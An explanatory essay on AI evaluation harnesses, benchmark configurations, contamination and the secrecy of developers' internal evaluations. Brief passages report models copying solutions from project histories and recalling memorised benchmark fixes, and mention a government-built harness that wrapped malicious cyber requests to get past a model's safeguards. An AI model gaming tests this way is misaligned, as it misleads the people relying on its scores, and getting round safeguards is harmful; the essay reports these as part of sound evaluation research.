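# Evaluation harnesses and undisclosed benchmark variants in frontier AI development

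## What an evaluation harness is, and what can go undisclosed

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and AI developers use benchmarks to measure what their models can do. An evaluation harness is the software that runs a model through those tasks. It composes the prompt, connects the model to tools, controls how much of the earlier conversation the model can see, ends the run and grades the result. A published score depends on both the model and the harness, but companies often name only the model.

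Harnesses mattered less when a test consisted of a question and an answer. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how evaluators used to treat models like chatbots, prompting them and judging their responses. Current models also work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps by using tools and changing files. Each step passes through the harness.

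*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures: one builds the context (the text the model sees at each step), one executes the model's action and records the outcome, and one stops the run. The model and these procedures make up the agent, and a separate scoring rule converts the record of the run into a number between 0 and 1. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a similar distinction between the agent harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, and the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks and grades the work. The wider sense of "harness", which includes the grader, is more useful for reading published scores because a change in any of these parts can change the score. A configuration is one full set of choices for a test run: the harness, its settings and budgets, the task set and the model version.

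### One repair task, from issue to score

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 issues that programmers reported in Python projects on GitHub. One of them, django-11790, concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. A form's username field had a limit of 254 characters, but the input box on the page did not enforce it. *SWE-bench_Verified_Mini_Agentic*, a documentation page for the testing toolkit EvalScope, includes the task and the test that checks the repair.

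The run starts when the harness composes a prompt. In EvalScope's version, the model receives the text of the issue but isn't told which file is at fault, so it has to find the form's code itself. The evaluator chooses the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and whether to include a worked example. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early harness for this kind of work. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 18.0% of a 300-task selection from SWE-bench, the larger collection behind SWE-bench Verified. Without the worked example it solved 16.3%, a drop of 1.7 percentage points, or about 9% of the original score.

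The request to the model also includes settings. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it answers or acts. These settings can fail to reach the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found in *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) that one cloud provider did not receive the correct effort setting for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

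The model now replies with an action, perhaps a search for the form's code. The actions it can take depend on the harness's tools. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a set of eight ready-made tools with a bare command line. When given only the command line, the smallest model in the study, Nemotron-3 30B, kept calling tools that did not exist there. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 66% of its runs without the eight tools ended after such a call. The largest model in the same family did better without the eight tools.

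Next the harness has to parse the reply to extract the command from the surrounding text. SWE-agent responds to a malformed reply with an error message and a request to try again, until it gets a valid one. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a similar rule in a much smaller harness, which adds the error message to the conversation and continues the loop. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a minimal harness that tolerated a single malformed reply. A strict parser can make a repair fail because of a formatting error, which has little to do with the model's ability to fix bugs in Django.

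Every file the model opens adds text to the conversation, which has to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. This is measured in tokens, or fragments of words. If the harness doesn't manage the conversation's length, the run ends with an error when the window overflows. Fan and colleagues ran four models on SWE-bench Verified without managing the conversation's length. On average, 78.7% of runs ended this way with a 32,000-token window, and 8.7% with a 128,000-token window. A harness can prevent this by replacing old tool output with a short stub (cutting) or by having the model summarise the older part of the conversation (compaction). One policy in the study did both, cutting once the conversation filled 60% of the usable window and summarising at 85%.

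After compaction, a model loses whatever the summary leaves out unless it can find it again. In a repair task, the edited code is still in the files. This may be why *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports no meaningful change in performance when the compaction threshold varied between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, at least for two models with million-token windows. Instructions that exist only in the conversation are easier to lose. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a model obeyed side constraints (conditions attached to a task besides its main goal) in 31.8% of cases after compaction, and in 99.7% when the experimenters put the constraint back after the summary. A benchmark that grades only the repaired code would not measure this drop in compliance.

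When a command fails or hangs, a harness can only pass the raw error to the model, or it can also repeat the call. The two fuller harnesses that Zhang and colleagues tested made up to three attempts, waiting longer before each retry, and the fullest also returned the run to an earlier state when the model got stuck in a loop. This may matter because, in their logs, models under the minimal harness often reached a plausible fix and then ran out of steps, or broke other parts of the program while trying to finish.

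A limit ends the run if the model does not finish. On SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 steps per task, while Fan and colleagues allowed 300. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut the limit on a program-writing benchmark from its original 1,000 steps to 300 to save money. What happens at the limit can also affect the score. SWE-agent had a budget of $4 per task and automatically submitted any existing edits when the money ran out, so a correct fix could count even if the model had not submitted it. A harness that discarded unfinished work would record the same edits as a failure.

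The grader then collects the difference between the original and edited code and runs the project's tests on the result. Anthropic explains that a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking those that already worked. For the Django task, the input box must now have the 254-character limit. Tests can contain assumptions of their own, even though they look objective. An audit of Terminal-Bench found tests that require a script to be at a particular location the instructions never mention. Some other benchmarks use a second model as the judge, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of judge can affect the score considerably.

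SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so each successful repair is worth 0.2 percentage points. Elicitation is researchers' term for the effort put into prompts, tools and budgets to get a model's best performance. This effort can change a score considerably. According to Epoch AI, changing only the agent part of the harness can shift GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11 points.

### Settings, tasks and model

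Readers of a published score rarely see all of these choices, and evaluators have no settled convention for which ones to report. NIST, the US government's standards institute, wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026). The missing information can concern the settings, the tasks or the model, and each kind of omission damages comparisons differently.

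Settings include the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the budgets. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. The reports used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which number to cite. If a report doesn't state the number of attempts, readers cannot tell whether a score came from a single try or the best of a thousand. When settings are missing, readers cannot identify what caused a gap between two scores. An outsider with access to the model and the tasks can fix this by running both sides of the comparison in one harness.

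Tasks can differ even when the benchmark's name stays the same. The evaluator may have used a subset, an older or corrected revision, or an internal version that nobody else has. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. Suppose a model solved 334 of those 477, or 70%. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8%, if it failed every missing task, to 71.4%, if it solved them all. That range of almost five points is wider than many of the gaps between leading models, and changing the harness would not remove it. EvalScope offers a 50-task subset, in which each task is worth two points. Moghadasi and Ghaderi consider it rational to use subsets, since a full run can cost thousands of dollars per model, and object only when this is undisclosed.

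There is also a good reason to keep tasks private. The issues in SWE-bench Verified and their fixes are public, so they may end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it means the model can recall a fix instead of working it out. A model with web access could also look up a fix during the test, so Fan and colleagues left out web search. A held-out set, whose tasks are kept from the public and ideally from developers too, guards against contamination, but outsiders cannot inspect the tasks for errors or check that two developers' models were tested on the same ones.

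Finally, the model tested may not be the one the reader has in mind. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved states of the model, and a developer can test one that it never releases. It can also test a version tuned for a particular purpose or one with the safeguards switched off. Safeguards can make a score misleading in either direction, because a model with them may refuse tasks it could complete, and a model without them is one that ordinary users cannot access. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that providers also silently redirect a model's public name to newer versions, so two papers written six months apart may both name GPT-4o but have tested different models. An undisclosed model version is the hardest of these omissions for an outsider to check, because the score may be accurate for the version tested, and rerunning the test on the released model neither confirms nor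 refutes it. A developer that tests several private versions can also bias the published score by choosing which result to report.

### Three readings of one score

Suppose a company reports that its new model scores 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues observe that people read such a score as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress, or the performance of an agent that someone might deploy. Each reading depends on different information.

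Someone who treats the 70% as a property of the model probably wants to know whether the model is better than a rival that scored 65%. But the two scores come from different models in different harnesses, so the five-point difference could come from either. A fair comparison holds the tasks, scoring and budgets fixed and runs every model in the same harness (a locked-harness comparison) or every model in every harness (a factorial comparison). The locked-harness comparison needs fewer runs, but its ranking holds only for the harness chosen. Judging by the Nemotron results above, a bare command line would suit the largest model in that family and severely disadvantage the smallest.

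A safety evaluator often wants to know the most a model could do, rather than how it compares with others. For this, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible harness and a budget that a capable user would reasonably spend. If the score is still rising at the highest budget available to them, evaluators should report it as a lower bound. The two aims conflict, because a harness tuned to get the most out of one model spoils its comparison with the others. Readers therefore need to know the evaluator's aim as well as the settings.

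The 70% is a poor measure of the field's progress without earlier results to compare it with. Anthropic writes that language models went from 40% to above 80% on SWE-bench Verified in a single year. Crediting that rise to better models requires knowing that the tasks and the grader stayed the same, how much harnesses improved and budgets grew, and whether contamination increased. Better harnesses probably account for some of the rise. METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, faced this problem when it expanded its task suite and moved to new testing software. According to OpenAI, METR announced the change and retested models under the new setup, which kept the estimates comparable.

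Zhang and colleagues consider only the remaining reading, as the performance of a deployed agent, to be well defined, because people deploy a model in a harness. This seems right, provided the product matches the test. A customer whose version has a lower effort setting, a tighter budget or stricter safeguards has bought a different configuration from the one that scored 70%. Customers also need to know the cost and how the evaluator counted attempts. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials. Its probability of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its probability of succeeding at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A programmer who can discard bad attempts may care about the higher figure, but a company whose customers use the agent directly has to plan around the lower one.

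## How developers use internal evaluations, and why they keep some of them private

Developers test a model throughout training to decide what to do next, using harnesses and settings that suit each decision. Customers usually first see the model's scores when it is released. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert estimates that leading companies concentrate on improving about 50 evaluations and report some of the public ones at the end. He does the same kind of work outside those companies, and helped train the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

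### Testing during development

Before a training run, developers choose the data mix (the proportions of code, web pages, mathematics and other text) and the hyperparameters (settings of the training process, such as the size of each update to the model). To make these choices, they train models that differ in one respect and compare their scores. The scores often differ only slightly, so the test must be precise enough to detect a gain of a point or so and use little enough compute to run repeatedly. In *Building on evaluation quicksand*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argues that this precision is the main thing companies gain from improving their internal evaluations.

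A half-trained model often can't write a clear answer, so developers give it multiple-choice questions and compare the probabilities it assigns to each option. Because this involves no random choice of words, the same model gets the same score each time. The method works well for choosing training data, although few people would use a finished model this way.

When a model writes out its answers to a benchmark, its score varies between runs. Lambert's team measured this variation while developing Olmo 3 by running 14 models three times on each benchmark. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of σ points, the gap between two models' averages over n runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A common rule of thumb is to trust a gap if it is at least twice its standard error. By that rule, trusting a one-point gap takes 8σ² runs of each model, which is the number in the last column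 below.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Standard deviation (points) | Runs per model for a one-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1.48 | 18 |
| AlpacaEval 3 | Open-ended chat | 1.24 | 13 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 0.88 | 7 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 0.56 | 3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.25 | 1 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.22 | 1 |

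These figures include only variation between runs. Randomness in training and the choice of questions add more variation, so a real comparison may need many more runs.

Repeating a test is expensive when each task takes an agent hours. Lambert quotes an estimate that a thorough run of a modern set of agent tests can cost more than $100,000, so developers have good reason to use fewer tasks and tighter limits while a model is in training. He also cites reruns of Terminal-Bench 2 in which GPT-5.2 scored 6 to 15 points higher with three to five times as long to finish. A test with a tight time limit might still rank two data mixes correctly, but it would understate what either model could do.

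Developers also use evaluations to compare checkpoints and pick one to release, which requires holding everything except the checkpoint fixed. If a harness lowers every checkpoint's score by four points, the comparison still holds, because the differences between scores stay the same. But if a rival company's harness lowers its model's score by only one point, the rival gains a three-point lead from the harness alone. Comparisons within a company can also be distorted, for example if a later checkpoint starts to write its answers in a format that the grader can't read. Lambert notes that a formatting mismatch can take a model from 60% to nearly zero.

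Training can also damage an ability that the model already had, which developers call a regression. To catch regressions, they need broad tests that they can run often and leave unchanged. Tests that earlier models nearly always passed are of little use for ranking the best models, but they are good for detecting regressions. A drop in scores doesn't identify the cause, however. Lambert describes three bugs in vLLM, a program for running models, that kept the success rate of Kimi K2's tool calls below 20%. Fixing them raised it to 99.9% with the same model. A developer that changed its serving software and its checkpoint together could easily attribute a drop in scores to the wrong change.

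As release approaches, tests have to resemble the product. Companies train their models in their own harnesses, so Lambert expects a different harness to understate what the models can do. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to rely on it. Anthropic also measures its coding agent, Claude Code, on its staff's real work. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, uses a Claude model to judge whether sessions clearly succeeded without corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The rate is probably a good guide to whether Claude Code helps Anthropic's engineers, but the tasks change from month to month, and nobody can run a competitor's model through the same sessions.

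When evaluators decide whether a model has reached a safety threshold, the more serious mistake is to underestimate the model. They therefore need strong elicitation and sometimes a version without safeguards, and they learn little from whether the model beats the previous checkpoint. Their findings can have immediate consequences. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company confined its unreleased model Astra to higher-security research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%.

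Evidence that is good enough for everyday development may be too weak for this decision. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its objections included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of giving calibrated answers. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* kept that objection while allowing for changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

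None of these uses requires one company's scores to be comparable with another's. Lambert treats a one-point gap between two companies' announcements as noise and larger gaps as at best a rough guide. One reason is that companies don't disclose which public benchmarks they optimise for and which they hold back for testing. MATH and GSM8K, two mathematics benchmarks, come with training questions that resemble the test questions. A company that isn't using these benchmarks to track its progress may sensibly train on them because they are good data. Its score then measures something different from the score of a company that didn't.

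### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Developers also rely on public benchmarks, and in 2026 OpenAI found serious faults in two that it had recommended. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was that the tests rejected correct fixes. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests check for three.

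The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set of 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to distinguish better models. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which were worth 6.2 percentage points. On one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning, which outsiders cannot normally see, showed that it had memorized roughly when Django introduced that parameter.

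OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used a judge model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment is good evidence that the models were trained on some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

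OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had presented as resistant to contamination. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which the company then reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five human engineers reviewed each task, and they identified 249 (34.1%).

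By then the best models had scored 80.3%. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the benchmark was sound, so at least 7.7 points came from broken tasks. Some of these had weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass, but the agent review gave this as the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark. At least 3.6 points must have come from tasks with other faults, such as tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. The models may have guessed what those tests required, or may already have known it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Lambert reports that one open model did something similar in 24% of its SWE-bench runs.

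These faults give developers a strong reason to correct benchmarks in-house or write their own. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, as they did for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. But correcting a benchmark in-house also creates a variant of it. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of them among the 418 that OpenAI did not find faulty. It scores 80% on the public version and 95.7% on the corrected one. A company that published the higher figure under the benchmark's old name would appear to have made a large advance.

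The choice of which tasks to audit can also affect a corrected score. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined tasks that its own model often failed. This method is good for finding tests that reject correct work, but it tends to miss tests that accept bad work. The SWE-bench Pro audit was better in this respect because it screened the whole public set and included a check for weak tests.

### Measures that outsiders cannot rerun

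Public benchmarks don't measure how much AI speeds up a company's own research. Anthropic and OpenAI have published internal measures of this, but outsiders lack the material to repeat them.

The simplest is a test that Anthropic runs whenever it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. It warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was and does not translate into faster training in practice. It considers the comparison between models more informative.

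That comparison depends on the starting code, the hardware, the harness, and each model's time and token budgets, none of which Anthropic gives in the article. If the later model could work for longer, some of the seventeenfold improvement came from the larger budget, though probably not all of it. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the budgets, without revealing the code.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, measures real work rather than tasks designed as tests. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal records, including Slack messages, and rated its AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked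 at this level in 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. The records are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the ratings. The result also depends heavily on how each piece of work is weighted. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks out of 100, each of which would take a person an hour, and the other 74 would each take an eight-hour day. Claude's share is 26% by number of tasks but only about 4% by time. The press accounts don't explain which approach Anthropic took. Some outsiders may eventually be able to check, because the company plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its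 employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

OpenAI used a similar method to assess tasks its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July 2026. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI discloses that "researcher" includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and that its usage data are incomplete. It does not publish the sessions or the classifier's error rate.

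OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and did not say how many there were. This could matter more than the classifier's errors. If 40 tasks out of 100 clearly succeeded, 10 clearly failed and 50 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 80%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

A company can make a private measure more credible by publishing a check on it. Anthropic did this for a test of research judgement, in which one Claude model compared a researcher's next step with a step proposed by another. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better in 64% of 129 cases. But Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher took a detour, and the judge might have been biased towards Claude's suggestions. The company therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were judged better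 only about 20% of the time. This shows that the judge did not automatically favour the AI, though it doesn't rule out some bias.

Such checks remain voluntary. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from the patchy information companies choose to release. OpenAI itself believes governments should require companies to publicly track progress in automating AI research.

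### Reasons for secrecy

OpenAI has promised to remain open about its research automation "while balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". Its advice to outside evaluators contains a similar exception. Neither statement distinguishes between evaluation tasks and the settings used to run them, although a good reason for keeping one private often doesn't justify withholding the other.

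Contamination is a good reason to hide tasks. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones. They also point out that testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer, who can record them. A developer testing its own model on its own computers can keep the questions secret more easily. But contamination is no reason to hide the number of attempts or the token budget, because a model can't learn answers from either.

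Another reason to keep evaluations private is to prevent gaming. Truong and colleagues review economic models in which an evaluator sets a test and a developer decides where to put its effort. If the developer knows exactly what counts, it can work on that and neglect everything else. Hidden questions make this harder. In one model, randomising how much each measure counts also helps, provided that the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does. This result supports hiding part of the scoring as well as the tasks.

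The argument that secrecy prevents gaming assumes that the evaluator and the developer are different parties. A company that writes its own test already knows the questions and the scoring, so hiding them from the public doesn't stop it from gaming the test. To prevent gaming, it would have to hide them from its own training teams. Secrecy does keep the questions out of other companies' training data, but that is part of the earlier argument about contamination.

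Truong and colleagues would keep a benchmark's content private but publish its design, which covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their example is the SAT, the American university entrance test, whose owner keeps the questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Their definitions of content and design don't mention tools or budgets. Tools and budgets seem to belong with the published information, since they help readers interpret a score and rarely reveal a question.

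Developers can have good reason to hide both tasks and settings when they are hazardous. A set of questions about making a weapon is dangerous in itself, and so are some harnesses. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, used Codex to build a harness that wrapped malicious cyber requests in a reusable pattern for getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards. Publishing that harness would have given attackers a working tool. Developers could usually publish the budget, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place much more safely.

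The product secrets in an evaluation are mostly in its settings. The prompts, tools and context management in a company's harness may help make its product better than a rival's, and Interconnects describes evaluation configurations as very sensitive. That is a reasonable case for withholding the text of a prompt or the code of a tool, but a much weaker one for withholding the effort level, the time limit or the list of tasks, from which a rival would learn little. Token counts are harder to judge because they might reveal how efficient a model is. Some companies publish the harness anyway. Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, is open source, and in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety used it to reproduce the results OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

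Licensing could also prevent a developer from publishing tasks. Interconnects predicted in 2024 that good evaluations would come to cost millions of dollars and that specialist companies would license them to developers. A supplier that sells the same questions to several customers needs them to stay secret, but it has little interest in how many attempts each customer allows. Licensing is a plausible explanation, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't give it as a reason in the documents discussed above.

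Developers have a reason to withhold an unreleased model's name and results, which could reveal their plans to competitors. This reason no longer applies once the model is released, and it doesn't justify hiding the tasks or settings unless those would also reveal an unannounced product.

Critics suspect that companies have other motives. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) complains that OpenAI set and defined its own research goal, measured its own progress and published the result. Truong and colleagues worry that the owners of private benchmarks may favour paying clients or affiliated models. Interconnects mentions rumours that major companies use special prompts for important benchmarks. Lambert had earlier dismissed big technology companies' evaluations as marketing.

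Secrecy alone doesn't reveal a company's motive, because a company protecting its test and one protecting its image may both publish a score and little else. Withholding the number of attempts or the budget is more suspicious, since the stated reasons for secrecy rarely cover those details, but it could also be carelessness. In the 2024 essay, Lambert gives a less cynical explanation than he had before. He says companies adapt their evaluations to their own needs until the results are hard for anyone else to interpret, even though the technical teams mean well.

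## Experiments on fixed-question tests: one model, several configurations

The effect of a configuration is easiest to measure on fixed-question tests, because the model has no tools or long conversation to manage. Researchers have kept the model and the questions the same, changed only how the harness presents questions and grades answers, and found that scores still changed, sometimes by tens of points.

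The problem became widely known in 2023 through the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by the company Hugging Face. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower there than in its own paper on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to software. The leaderboard used a harness from the research group EleutherAI, while the LLaMA team had adapted the code of the benchmark's creators. Stanford's evaluation suite, HELM, had a third version. Hugging Face ran the same models through all three, with these results for four of them:

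| Model | Original code (%) | HELM (%) | EleutherAI harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

In the EleutherAI harness, LLaMA 65B lost about 15 points and fell behind Falcon 40B, while GPT-NeoX gained 7, so no fixed correction could convert one version's scores into another's. The versions differed more in their scoring than in their prompts, which varied by only a few words, such as whether "Choices:" came before the options.

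EleutherAI's contributors soon changed their harness to match the original code, but this didn't make published MMLU scores comparable. In 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* criticized developers for still reporting scores obtained with non-standard prompts.

### One question, scored in different ways

One of the MMLU questions that Hugging Face prints is about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct answer is A, through protein transporters called GLUT4, while option C is through hexokinase. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose that after "Answer:" it gives 45% to "Glucose", 20% to "A", 15% to "B", 10% to "C" and 5% to "D", with the rest spread over other tokens.

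The original MMLU code uses likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities of only the four answer letters and picks the most probable. Here that is A, so the model gets the point, even though it would probably have written something else.

The alternative is for the harness to grade text that the model writes. In this example, the model starts with "Glucose" and might continue "enters through GLUT4 transporters". A person would accept this answer, but HELM's version of MMLU would mark it wrong because it required the letter A. A harness can reduce such failures by putting solved examples in the prompt to show the model the expected format. All three versions of MMLU used five examples.

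The old EleutherAI harness also used likelihoods, but it compared whole answers instead of letters. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers are at a disadvantage. If answer A has eight tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, its total is 0.5⁸, or about 0.004. If answer C has four tokens at 0.3 each, its total is 0.3⁴, or about 0.008, and the harness picks C. Many harnesses correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. Here, this amounts to comparing 0.5 with 0.3, so the harness picks A. The same model can therefore pass or fail the question depending on whether the harness corrects for length.

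With likelihood scoring, a model can't fail by phrasing a correct answer badly. But the evaluator needs access to the probabilities, which companies don't always provide for closed models. The method also doesn't let the model reason before answering.

### Libraries and API providers

Evaluators still implement simple tests differently. Epoch AI compared four popular libraries on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. EleutherAI's library sets the temperature to 0 by default, OpenAI's simple-evals and Groq's openbench use 0.5, and the library that OpenAI released with gpt-oss uses 1.0. Only some of the prompts include an instruction to think step by step. The simple-evals library also adds different standing instructions for different models, including a long set for two versions of Claude.

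Changing the prompt and temperature had little measurable effect on gpt-oss, a modern reasoning model. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across the configurations Epoch AI tried, a difference of about 12 questions. Scores varied by a similar amount when Epoch AI repeated the test without changing anything, so the experiment gives no good evidence that these settings affect scores, though it can't rule out an effect of a few points.

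The choice of API provider mattered much more. Anyone can host an open model, so evaluators often send their questions to a company that runs it for them. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers, averaging four runs for each. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, one of these models, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% on the best of 15 providers and below 40% on the worst.

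The low scores largely reflect failed requests. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty replies or cut the model off before it had finished. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them as wrong. Under that rule, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly scores 40% if half its replies never arrive. Fireworks was among the best providers when Epoch AI sent it requests directly, but rate limits lowered its scores when the requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to providers. In its regular evaluations, Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before publishing a score.

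These faults affected newer models more than established ones, which is unfortunate because people most want independent scores just after a release. Even when no requests fail, the program that runs the model can affect its answers. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) points out that these programs can differ in how they format a prompt or split it into tokens.

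### Twelve models in 26 configurations

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) found a much wider range than Epoch AI's six points. Google's open model gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89% on the same questions, depending only on the harness.

Parupudi tested 12 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters in 26 configurations, using 3,679 four-option questions from MMLU and three similar benchmarks. In 24 configurations, the models wrote their answers. These combined six orders of the options with four prompt formats, one of which labelled the options with digits instead of letters. The other two configurations used likelihood scoring. Temperature was zero throughout, so random word choice can't explain the differences between configurations.

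Changing only the labels changed which of the two strongest models came first. Gemma4-31b led in all six orders with a plain letter format, while qwen3-14b led in all six with digits, by at least 91 questions. Under likelihood scoring, gemma4-31b fell to ninth place once and tenth place once, and mixtral-8x7b, eleventh in the standard configuration, finished within three questions of first place both times.

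The harness allowed only eight tokens for an answer and marked it wrong if it couldn't find a valid label, so a model that began with a sentence could run out of space before giving its choice. Even the top-scoring model got only 60% to 63% with digits, which suggests that many answers were marked wrong for reasons like this. The higher scores with letters therefore don't show that the models understand science better in that format. Parupudi recorded how often the harness found no label but didn't separate these failures from wrong answers in the analysis.

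The two likelihood configurations changed the task as well as the scoring. They measured how probable each option was as a continuation of the question, without ever showing the model the list of options. A question worded "which of the following" makes little sense without that list. This probably accounts for part of Parupudi's finding that the scoring method mattered more than the prompt format or the order of the options.

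The paper traces these changes to individual questions. Parupudi calls a question robust for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26, and fragile otherwise. On average, of the questions a model answered correctly in the standard configuration, it got 85% wrong in at least one other configuration.

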